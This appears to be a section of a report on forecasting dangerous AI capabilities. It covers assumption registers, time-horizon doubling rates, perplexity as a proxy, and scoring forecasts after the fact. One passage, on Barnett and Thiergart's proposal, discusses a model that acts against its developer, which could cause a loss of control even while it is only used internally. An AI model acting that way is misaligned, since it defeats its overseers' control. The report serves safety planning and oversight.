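| AI tools will not noticeably speed up the company's research | Yes | Yes | Signpost, shaping and hedging |
| Enough security engineers will be free to start in October 2027 | Yes | Yes, if other projects need them | Reserve or hire them early |
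| The next order of chips will arrive on time | No, because a delay would probably push the crossing later | Yes | None needed for this plan |
| Building the safeguards will remain legal | Yes | Hardly | Record it and move on |

A key assumptions check on the forecast would miss the row about engineers, because their availability doesn't affect when a model will cross the threshold. But if the engineers aren't free until March 2028, the safeguards will be five months late even if the forecast is right. A company that checks only its forecasts will miss such assumptions about lead time.

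For the assumption about research speed, the company could try a shaping action, such as limiting how much computing power its AI agents can use for research. An intelligence agency rarely has this kind of control over a foreign government. But the limit would slow progress the company wants, so staff might relax it just when it starts to matter. A hedge does not depend on such restraint. If security against theft takes 15 months and the filters take six, the company could start the security work at once and leave the filters for later. It would pay for some work earlier than necessary, but it would no longer be eleven months behind if the threshold were crossed in February 2028.

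### Evidence on accuracy

Agencies widely adopted these techniques without finding out whether they made analysis more accurate. Heuer, who did much to promote them, noted in 2009 that no part of the US intelligence community had the authority or resources to test them systematically. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a RAND study based on interviews with managers and analysts, found no agency that routinely measured the techniques' effect on the quality of analysis.

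They also ran a small study of their own, reading 63 intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014:

| Papers | Number read | Visible use of a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and DIA papers on four topics, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

Most of the papers written without a technique predicted that current trends would continue, and many did not state or question the assumptions behind that prediction. The papers that used one considered a wider range of outcomes and separated assumptions from judgements somewhat better, but the warning signs in some of these papers were too general to detect or measure.

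Only one of the 63 papers was built around an assumptions check. Its analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each, they weighed the evidence on both sides, explored what would follow if it was wrong, and looked for signs that it had once been true but no longer was. In an appendix, they gave their confidence in each assumption, including dissents, and rated how much the conclusion depended on it. This is close to a register, though Artner and colleagues thought it would suit working-level readers better than a senior official who wanted a single prediction.

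The study supports only a modest conclusion. The researchers could see which papers used a technique, and careful analysts may be more inclined to use one. Part of the result is nearly true by definition, since a paper built around alternative scenarios is bound to do well on considering alternatives. The researchers also did not check whether any of the papers turned out to be right.

The experiments they reviewed gave mixed results. In a study published in 2000 by the Joint Military Intelligence College, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. In 2004 researchers at the Mitre Corporation tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list as many explanations as they can and look for evidence against each. The method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes,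 but only in people with no professional intelligence background. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasts, found in two experiments that developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Other researchers found that appointing a devil's advocate sometimes left people more confident in their original view.

*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), by David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami, describes a later experiment that compared analysts who had just learned to analyse competing hypotheses with colleagues without that training, who used whatever method they liked. Both groups estimated probabilities that the researchers could check against calculated answers, and the group without the training was slightly more accurate. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaged them across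 analysts, the average error fell by 61 per cent.

None of these experiments tested the key assumptions check, so they are weak evidence for or against it. The check is also less demanding than the analysis of competing hypotheses, which requires a separate judgement for each combination of evidence and explanation. But the uneven record of better-known techniques is a reason not to assume that the check improves accuracy.

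Many analysts told Artner and colleagues that the techniques take too long, although supporters reply that time spent early saves time in editing. Other critics worry that a fixed routine crowds out expert intuition or turns into box-ticking. Welton Chang, Mandel, Tetlock and a colleague warned in 2018 that a technique designed to correct an error in one direction can push people too far in the other. For example, after listing ways a forecast could fail, staff may be more worried than the evidence justifies and approach the next forecast the same way.

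Defenders of the techniques can answer most of this criticism by making more modest claims for them. Davis called structured analysis "insurance" against relying only on one's own thinking, unstructured debate with colleagues and the boss's opinion. Even if it doesn't make the original forecast more accurate, a written list of assumptions lets readers substitute their own and see whether the conclusion changes, and it lets a reviewer find out later which assumption failed.

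This is a good argument for a register, but it holds only if the list contains the assumptions people actually relied on and somebody later goes back to it. Staff who know that outsiders will read the list may instead choose assumptions that are easy to defend.

An AI company should probably use different methods to make a forecast accurate and to make it reviewable. It can get a more accurate probability by averaging independent estimates from several people, and it can make the forecast reviewable by running an assumptions check and keeping the result. It is also easier for companies than for intelligence agencies to find out whether the check helps, because companies test new models every few months and could have some teams use the check and others not.

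### A check on one sentence

Suppose that in January 2027 a company's staff write, "Our next model will not cross the threshold for biological weapons within six months."

Writing the judgement down exposes some problems. If the next model is delayed until August, the sentence will come true however dangerous that model is. It would also come true if an existing model crossed the threshold in May with better tools. The staff therefore change it to "No model we hold, released or not, will cross the biological weapons threshold before 1 July 2027." They also need a second forecast that covers the lead time for the safeguards.

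They then list the premises and challenge each one:

| Premise | Challenge | Must it be true? | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our best current model is well below the threshold | The last full test was in October, before staff added new tools | Yes | A repeat test with the new tools gives a much higher score |
| Our tests would reveal the ability if a model had it | A low score may reflect poor elicitation | Yes | Outside testers get much more out of the same model |
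| The next model will improve on this one about as much as this one did on the last | The new training run is larger | Yes | Early versions from the run score well above the trend |
| Better tools and fine-tuning will add little by July | Nobody has measured how much they added in the past six months | Yes | A change of tools alone raises scores noticeably |
| AI will not speed up the design of later models | Models designed from now on will not be ready by July | No | Not needed |
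| Our filters will stop dangerous requests | The threshold concerns what a model can do without safeguards | No | Not needed |

The two-year forecast depended on the premise about AI speeding up research, but this forecast doesn't because it covers too short a period. Faster research could still produce better tools by July, which the fourth premise covers. People are likely to list the premise about filters because it reassures them, but it belongs to the later judgement about whether the safeguards are good enough.

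Two of the four surviving premises concern the present, so the staff can start checking them this week by repeating the October test and giving the model to outsiders.

The list can also show that the original sentence was too confident. Suppose the staff think each of the four premises is 90 per cent likely to hold, and treat them as independent. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one fails. If a crossing follows in a quarter of those cases, and never happens otherwise, the overall chance of a crossing is about 9 per cent (0.34 × 0.25). These inputs are guesses, and the premises are probably not independent, since poor elicitation would make both the current model and the next one look weaker than they are. But on their own estimates, the staff should have written "very unlikely" instead of "will not".

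## Writing an assumption so that it can be tested

Different companies' forecasts usually rest on similar assumptions. Forecasters assume that they have thought of the right dangers, that their tests measure those dangers, that testers bring out most of what a model can do, and that progress will continue at some past rate. A company can therefore start its list with these assumptions. Wording each one so that events could prove it wrong is harder.

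### Seven common assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list seven assumptions that developers make when they use tests on today's models to predict the dangers of later ones. The list centres on "precursor" abilities, which early-warning tests look for. Barnett and Thiergart also judge whether a developer could justify each assumption.

| Assumption | Question for the company | Could a developer justify it? |
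|---|---|---|
| Coverage of threats | Have we thought of every way the next models could cause harm? | Perhaps one day for misuse by people, but not for AI systems acting on their own |
| Valid proxies | Do our test tasks measure the precursor abilities? | Perhaps for misuse, but nobody knows how for AI systems acting on their own |
| Necessary precursors | Does a model have to gain the precursor first? | Not rigorously at present |
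| Elicitation | Would our testers have found the precursor ability if the model had it? | Perhaps for misuse, but nobody knows how for AI systems acting on their own |
| Compute gap | Is the distance between precursor and danger large enough for a test to fall inside it? | No |
| Tracked inputs | Are we following everything that makes models better? | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
| Accurate forecasts | Do predictions based on our tests come true? | Not without a track record, and none existed in 2024 |

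The compute gap is the extra computing power that separates a model with the precursor ability from one with the dangerous ability. Like Anthropic's original safety buffer, it has to be larger than the growth allowed between tests, or a model can gain both abilities before anyone tests it. Barnett and Thiergart write that no method exists for predicting how large the gap is, or even whether there is one. Both abilities might come from the same improvement and appear together.

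A model can also cross the gap without more training. The companion paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a set of memory flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. An entry that measured the gap only in training compute would have shown no change, so the wording needs to cover better tools and algorithms as well.

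### Halting, or planning for failure

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish a list of their assumptions, justify each one and let outside experts review the justifications. Development would stop if tests showed too high a chance of danger, if the developer gave no list, or if the experts found the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the experts would have to judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability".

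Barnett and Thiergart say that few of the seven assumptions could pass at present, so their proposal would in effect halt any developer whose safety case depends on predicting its next models from tests. The standard may be less strict than it sounds, because if each assumption is 95 per cent likely to hold, and they are independent, there is still a 30 per cent chance that at least one fails.

A company could instead mark an assumption "unsupported" and plan for its failure, as in RAND's assumption-based planning. Developers would find this much easier, which is a good reason to be suspicious of it, because a company could mark all seven assumptions "unsupported", change nothing else and claim to be transparent. A company threatened with a halt would have to find some evidence.

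The threat also gives staff a strong reason to overstate their evidence, because an honest entry could stop the company. Outside experts would struggle to catch this, since they have no better way to predict the compute gap than the staff do. The register would be more useful if staff admitted what they don't know than if they filled it with confident justifications.

The choice depends mostly on what a company could still do after an assumption fails. Suppose the compute gap for biological weapons turns out to be much smaller than expected, and a new model unexpectedly has the dangerous ability. Thorough tests before release could still detect the ability, and the company could then withhold the model. It would also need security good enough to prevent theft, which it can build in advance. If that security is in place, it seems reasonable to record the assumption as unsupported and continue.

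Holding back the release may not help if the danger is a model that acts against its developer. Barnett and Thiergart point out that training such a model and using it inside the company could itself lead to a loss of control. Any protection therefore has to be ready before training starts. If the company has no protection that would work, it can plan for the assumption's failure only by not training the model, and the two approaches lead to the same decision.

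A regulator could therefore order a halt when a company has no workable protection against an assumption's failure, whether or not the company can justify the assumption. Companies might exaggerate their protections instead of their evidence, but outsiders can test protections by attacking a filter or trying to break into a network. Nobody can yet check a claim about the size of the compute gap.

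### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AI that matches or exceeds 99 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They write that the company can prepare safeguards against misuse "based on forecasts of when the threshold will be achieved". They also set out five core assumptions and give several pages of evidence for most of them.

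| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Signpost in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies will keep using the current paradigm of large-scale computing, learning and search | Either progress stalls, or a new method makes many of the plans obsolete | Two falsifying conditions, without a measurement or date |
| AI will not stop improving at human level | The company prepares for abilities that never arrive | None |
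| The timing of powerful AI is uncertain, and it could plausibly arrive by 2030 | The company may neglect slower and better safety research | None |
| AI could plausibly speed up its own development | Some preparation for rapid progress goes to waste | None |
| Abilities grow fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort grow | A dangerous ability could arrive before anyone has prepared for it | Three limits on acceptable jumps, only partly measurable |

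The assumptions about human-level ability, timing and acceleration are precautionary. They lead the company to prepare for something that may never happen, so if they are wrong, the main harm is wasted effort. They are also hard to refute, because an event can be plausible and still not occur. The lack of signposts for them is therefore a minor fault.

Signposts matter more for paradigm continuation and approximate continuity, because the company relies on these assumptions to limit what it has to prepare for. Shah and colleagues identify two ways the assumption of paradigm continuation could be wrong. If progress nearly stopped before AI became dangerous, much of the safety work would be unnecessary, but little harm would follow. If a new paradigm replaced the current one, the company would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach.

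This states the effect of failure well, and some figures in the supporting evidence could serve as signposts. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year, and better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. But Shah and colleagues do not say how far growth would have to fall for the assumption to count as failing. Slower growth would in any case point to the less harmful failure. A better signpost for a change of paradigm would be a system that matched the best models on broad tests while making little use of learning.

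Approximate continuity comes closer to being testable. Shah and colleagues can accept sudden jumps in capability that are not too large, too frequent or too general. A jump is too large if a model goes from "completely incapable to reliably capable" at a task in one step. They do not specify how many jumps would be too many, or how many tasks a jump would have to affect to be too general.

Their evidence could close part of this gap. They cite research that predicted average scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points when computing power grew tenfold. A signpost could use the same numbers: "After a tenfold increase in training compute, a model's average score on our broad test suite is more than 20 points above the forecast." One such result would be a clear reason to review the continuity assumption, though it would not disprove it.

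Shah and colleagues assume that AI abilities grow smoothly relative to inputs, and explicitly not relative to time. If AI systems did most of a company's research, research effort could rise tenfold in a few months, and abilities could improve abruptly without violating the assumption. Lead times are measured in months, so a company that needs 15 months to build its safeguards also needs a separate entry stating how fast it assumes the inputs will grow.

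The paper comes closest to a working signpost when it discusses goal drift, a risk that Google DeepMind has put off addressing. In goal drift, a model's aims change as it learns during use. Shah and colleagues think current models learn too little this way for the risk to be pressing, but write that it is important to keep monitoring the ability. They mention ARC-AGI, a benchmark that tests for it. To complete the signpost, they would only need to add a score and name someone to track the results.

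### Perplexity as a proxy

Forecasters often can't measure the ability they care about, so they track a proxy that is easier to measure and assume that the two change together. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about one such assumption.

The measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers usually use the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss. They measure it after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, companies reward the model for solving problems and behaving well.

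*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based on perplexity and other measures, which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI also published its own figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

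Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the same data show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A capability forecast based on loss alone would have missed nearly all the progress of those years, because that progress came from later stages of training. The data therefore don't show that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast.

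Anthropic's chief science officer made the same objection in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, recounts that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. A Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

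Pachocki had already named the neglect of later training as a weakness, along with the difficulty of comparing companies, the lack of a link to practical safety tests, and uncertainty about how low loss can go. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore agree on much of the evidence but disagree about how far a limit on loss can be relied on.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of the problem using models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as among the best reasoning models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds at the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. A slowdown of that size might still be worthwhile, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis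 of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, supported the cap as one measure among several.

They also pointed out that companies could game perplexity. A developer could train a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. A proxy may therefore stop working once a company has a reason to manipulate it, even if it worked when the company was only monitoring it.

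"Perplexity tracks capability" is therefore too loose for a register. An entry has to specify what the proxy stands for and how the company will use it. A testable version would be "Any two of our models with equal pretraining loss will score within ten points of each other on our capability index after all training." GPT-4o and o3 would have broken this by 12 points. They would not count against the narrower claim that loss predicts how well a model will perform before reinforcement learning.

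### The fields of an entry

An entry needs nine fields:

| Field | What to write | Sign of a weak entry |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | One claim, with a measure, a number and a period | Two people could disagree about whether it came true |
| Forecast served | The forecast and the decision that depend on it | "General planning" |
| Evidence | The main sources for and against, with dates | Only supporting evidence |
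| Confidence | The probability that the assumption holds | "High" or "amber" |
| Effect if false | The change in the forecast, in months, and in the decision | "Timelines may change" |
| Signpost | A result that would show failure early enough to act | The failure itself |
| Owner | One person who watches the signpost and can call for a new decision | A department |
| Review date | A day in the calendar | "Ongoing" |
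| Outcome | Blank at first, then "held", "failed" or "cannot tell", with the measurement | Missing, or filled in from memory |

The assumptions log in the British government's *AQuA Book* covers about half of these fields, and a company can adopt most of them unchanged. But the person who approves an assumption may have no reason to think about it again, so a capability register also needs an owner who will revisit the assumption.

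It is also worth changing the confidence field to a percentage. The red, amber and green ratings in the government log let analysts see at a glance which assumptions were shaky, but nobody can later show that "amber" was wrong. If staff write "70 per cent" on thirty assumptions, about twenty-one should hold, and a reviewer can count how many did.

One field records which forecasts each assumption supports, so it is clear which ones to redo when an assumption fails. This field also helps keep the list short, because an assumption that supports no forecast or decision can be removed.

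A key assumptions check often produces premises too broad for one entry. "Our tests work" contains at least two claims: that the tasks measure the right ability, and that the testers elicited it. Either can be false while the other is true, and they need different signposts, so they should go in separate entries.

### From 16 hours to 160

Suppose that in January 2027 a company sets a threshold at software tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks. Its best model has a 50 per cent time horizon of 16 hours, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours, however long the model itself takes. The safeguards will take 15 months to put in place.

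The starting figure comes from a real model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR measured a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's researchers were using by March 2026. The best models have improved since then, so the invented company is somewhat behind the frontier.

Going from 16 hours to 160 takes log₂(160 ÷ 16) = 3.32 doublings. Multiplying this by the doubling time gives the months until the crossing:

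| Doubling time | Months until 160 hours | If work on safeguards starts today |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 23.3 | Ready 8 months early |
| 4.5 months | 15 | Ready just in time |
| 4 months | 13.3 | Nearly 2 months late |
| 3.5 months | 11.6 | More than 3 months late |

The assumed doubling time affects when the company must start because plausible values fall on both sides of 4.5 months. If the doubling time is seven months, the company can wait until September to start, but if it is four months, the company is already late.

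The seven-month doubling time is METR's original estimate, from a paper published in March 2025. METR noted then that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for this. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a later METR update found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models. In 2026, Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months.

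Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, based on how well different curves predicted held-out data. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

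A reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives one decent reason to distrust the faster figures. It found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The progress of models that passed through this easier range in 2024 would have seemed to speed up more than it did.

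Anthropic's own examples allow a rough check. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. Task length therefore doubled every 2.7 months in the first year, which includes the easy stretch, and every four months in the second, which is entirely beyond it. Fithian's objection doesn't seem to apply to the four-month rate, although that rate is based here on only two models.

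The measurement for Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95 per cent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time over the second year would be 6.6 months at the bottom of that range and 2.2 months at the top. METR had few very long tasks, and often estimated how long they would take a person instead of measuring it.

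Cotra's article also shows how quickly a doubling-time assumption can fail. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, based mainly on the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year. By March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. Readers could see which number to change because Cotra had written down the doubling time.

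The company's decision depends far more on whether it uses the trend since 2019, which has a doubling time of seven months, or the trend since 2024, which has one of four months, than on uncertainty in how long people take over the tasks. Better statistics would not settle that choice. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. If the doubling time is four months, a 10 per cent change either way gives a crossing in 12 to 14.6 months, which is too soon in either case.

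The starting horizon needs its own entry. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at one doubling every four months. If the company's true starting horizon is 37 hours rather than 16, the crossing could come in eight or nine months. The error would matter less if the company defined its threshold on the same set of tasks, because it would then affect both the starting horizon and the threshold.

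A horizon is also a proxy for danger. The company assumes that a model is dangerous if it succeeds half the time on four-week tasks, but not if it does so only on one-week tasks. If many agents working together can do dangerous work by splitting it into one-week pieces, the four-week threshold is too high, even if the company accurately forecasts when a model will reach it.

### Two entries compared

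The company's planners have drafted a schedule based on the seven-month rate, with work on safeguards starting on 1 September 2027. Here are two ways to record the assumption behind it:

| Field | Testable entry | Entry too vague to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | From 1 January 2027 to 1 December 2028, the 50 per cent time horizon of our best model, released or not, will double no faster than once every seven months, starting from 16 hours on our fixed task suite | AI progress will continue broadly in line with historical trends |
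| Forecast served | No model we hold will reach 160 hours before 1 December 2028, so work on safeguards can start on 1 September 2027 | Long-term safety planning |
| Evidence | For: METR's 2025 estimate of seven months. Against: later estimates of 3.5 to 4 months for recent models. Few test tasks are as long as 160 hours | Published benchmarks and expert judgement |
| Confidence | 20 per cent, the average of five estimates made separately | Reasonably high |
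| Effect if false | At a four-month rate, the crossing comes in February 2028, about ten months before the safeguards are ready | Plans may need revisiting |
| Signpost | A horizon of 24 hours or more in the test on 1 April 2027, or 36 hours or more on 1 July | A significant change in the pace of progress |
| Owner | The head of capability testing, by name, who can call a meeting to move the start date | The safety team |
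| Review date | 8 April 2027, then 8 July 2027 | Ongoing |
| Outcome | Blank until the crossing or 1 December 2028, whichever comes first | Blank |

The vague entry can't fail because the four-month and seven-month rates are both historical trends. If a model crossed the threshold in February 2028, staff could say progress had followed the trend since 2024, and if none had crossed it by December, they could point to the trend since 2019 instead. The entry's other fields don't help, since nobody has agreed what counts as "significant" or who would have to notice it.

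The testable entry rules out some results. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it should be about 22 hours in April and 29 in July. If it doubles every four months, it should be about 27 and 45. The signposts, 24 hours in April and 36 in July, fall between these predictions. But if the company's measurements are as uncertain as METR's was for Opus 4.6, the April test will hardly distinguish between the two rates. Before relying on that test, the company should add longer tasks and give the same tasks to both the old model and the new one.

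If the true rate is four months, even a perfect signpost would come too late for the safeguards to be ready on time. They would be almost five months late if the company started work as soon as the April result came in, and less than two months late if it started in January. The entry shows this on the day the planners write it. It also records the staff's view that the schedule's assumption has only a 20 per cent chance of being true. Together, these give anyone who reads the entry a strong reason to start the work in January.

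## Checking forecasts and assumptions after the fact

The outcome field of a register entry stays blank until the forecast period ends. Staff then have to decide whether the event happened, score the probability they gave it, and check each assumption separately, even if the forecast came true. Deciding whether the event happened is much easier if they settled in advance how to do it.

### The resolution rule

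A resolution rule, written at the same time as the forecast, states what will count as the event, whose measurement will settle it and who decides in a doubtful case. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), an interim report on a survey in which 421 people forecast the year's AI progress, shows why these details matter. In one question, respondents forecast the best score on a set of software problems. OpenAI had reported 71.7 per cent for its o3 model, but the model had five attempts at each problem. The organisers accepted only single-attempt scores, because a working engineer can't see the hidden tests that show which attempt succeeded.

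The rule should also specify who runs the test. The survey's organisers told forecasters that o3 had scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That figure came from OpenAI, but the organisers resolved the question using Epoch AI's tests, on which o3's best score was closer to 18.7 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Forecasters who reasoned upwards from 25 per cent therefore started too high.

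The invented company with a threshold at 160-hour tasks could use this rule: "The crossing date is the first day on which any model we hold has a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 160 hours on version 3 of our task suite, using the best tools staff have that day. If outside testers get a higher figure, we use theirs."

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined six years of forecasts by Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. For about 20 per cent of the forecasts with a numerical probability, nobody could say clearly whether the event had happened, usually because the forecast was worded too loosely. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged the outcomes, a check that a company lacks if its forecasters judge their own. The experts agreed on 90 per cent of the 50 forecasts they both judged.

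### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave 80 per cent to something that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who gave it 20 per cent scores 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across their forecasts.

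The 2025 survey included four questions about OpenAI's safety framework, each on whether the company would raise its own risk rating in a particular category by the end of the year.

| Category and rise in rating | Median forecast | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
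| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | No answer, because OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The average over the three scored questions is 0.26. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25.

The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose staff privately think a crossing has a 30 per cent chance but would prefer to publish 10 per cent. If they publish 30, they can expect a score of 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²). If they publish 10, they can expect a worse score of 0.25. The penalty on one forecast is small, and staff may accept it to publish a reassuring number, but it adds up over many forecasts.

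A single result is weak evidence about a forecaster's reliability. Suppose a company repeatedly puts the chance of a threshold crossing at 10 per cent. A reviewer thinks the company is equally likely to be right or complacent, and that the true chance is 30 per cent if it is complacent. If the period passes without a crossing, the probability that the company is complacent falls only from 50 to 44 per cent. If a model does cross, that probability rises to 75 per cent. This is a fair reason for concern, but there is still a one in four chance that the company was right and unlucky.

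With twenty such forecasts, the reviewer could expect about two crossings from an accurate company and six from a complacent one. A reviewer who treated four or more as a sign of complacency would be wrong roughly one time in eight. But a company with five thresholds and one forecast a year for each would need four years to collect twenty forecasts, and these would not be independent, since one unexpectedly strong model could cross several thresholds at once. Staff can build a record faster by also forecasting how the next model will score on each dangerous-capability test. That record shows how well they predict test scores, but it doesn't guarantee that they can predict whether a model will cross a threshold.

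### Track records

In the Canadian study, Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts, who had given each one a numerical probability in the internal versions of their reports. The average Brier score was 0.074, better than the 0.240 they would have scored by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases.

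The analysts were mainly underconfident. Events they rated 75 per cent likely happened more often than that, and events they rated 25 per cent likely happened less often. When the researchers moved each forecast to a more extreme point on the analysts' own scale (from 75 to 90 per cent, for instance), the typical gap between stated and actual frequency fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The researchers warned other organisations against copying this correction without first studying their own forecasts, or deriving one from a small set of forecasts.

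A low Brier score can also mean that the questions were easy. A forecaster who gives a 2 per cent chance to wars that almost never start will score very well. The follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no evidence that easy topics were the main reason for the analysts' success. Even so, the analysts mostly forecast the behaviour of governments and armed groups over a year or less, and people forecasting AI have had less success.

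In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity, and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record on earlier questions of many kinds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. On four questions about AI, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and experts 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it reached that level that month.

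The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so forecasters don't always underestimate technology. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend either. A company should therefore score a plain extrapolation alongside its own forecasts. If staff do no better than the extrapolation, the company doesn't yet have a reason to give weight to their extra reasoning.

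The tournament also gives little reason to trust good short-term forecasters on distant questions. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views about catastrophic risk by 2100.

Biology forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

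The other error came from a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and let about half of them use AI models from the summer of 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result:

| Share of novices who finished all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
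|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. But the result is hard to reconcile with the 27 per cent that the median forecaster expected.

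Together, the two surveys suggest that AI gained the knowledge sooner than experts expected, but that the knowledge helped beginners less than they expected. This casts doubt on the assumption that a high score on a written test means practical help in a laboratory. The doubt matters because companies rely heavily on written tests to judge whether a model has crossed a biological threshold.

### Right dates and wrong assumptions

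The biology results also show how a forecast can be right by accident. Suppose someone in 2024 forecast that AI would greatly improve novices' laboratory work in 2030, assuming that it would match top virologists on the written test that year and that practical help would follow at once. If the practical help does arrive in 2030, the forecast will get an excellent score, but both assumptions will have been wrong. AI will have matched the virologists five years earlier than assumed, and the practical help will have taken five years longer to follow. Anyone who used the same assumptions to forecast something else would be badly misled.

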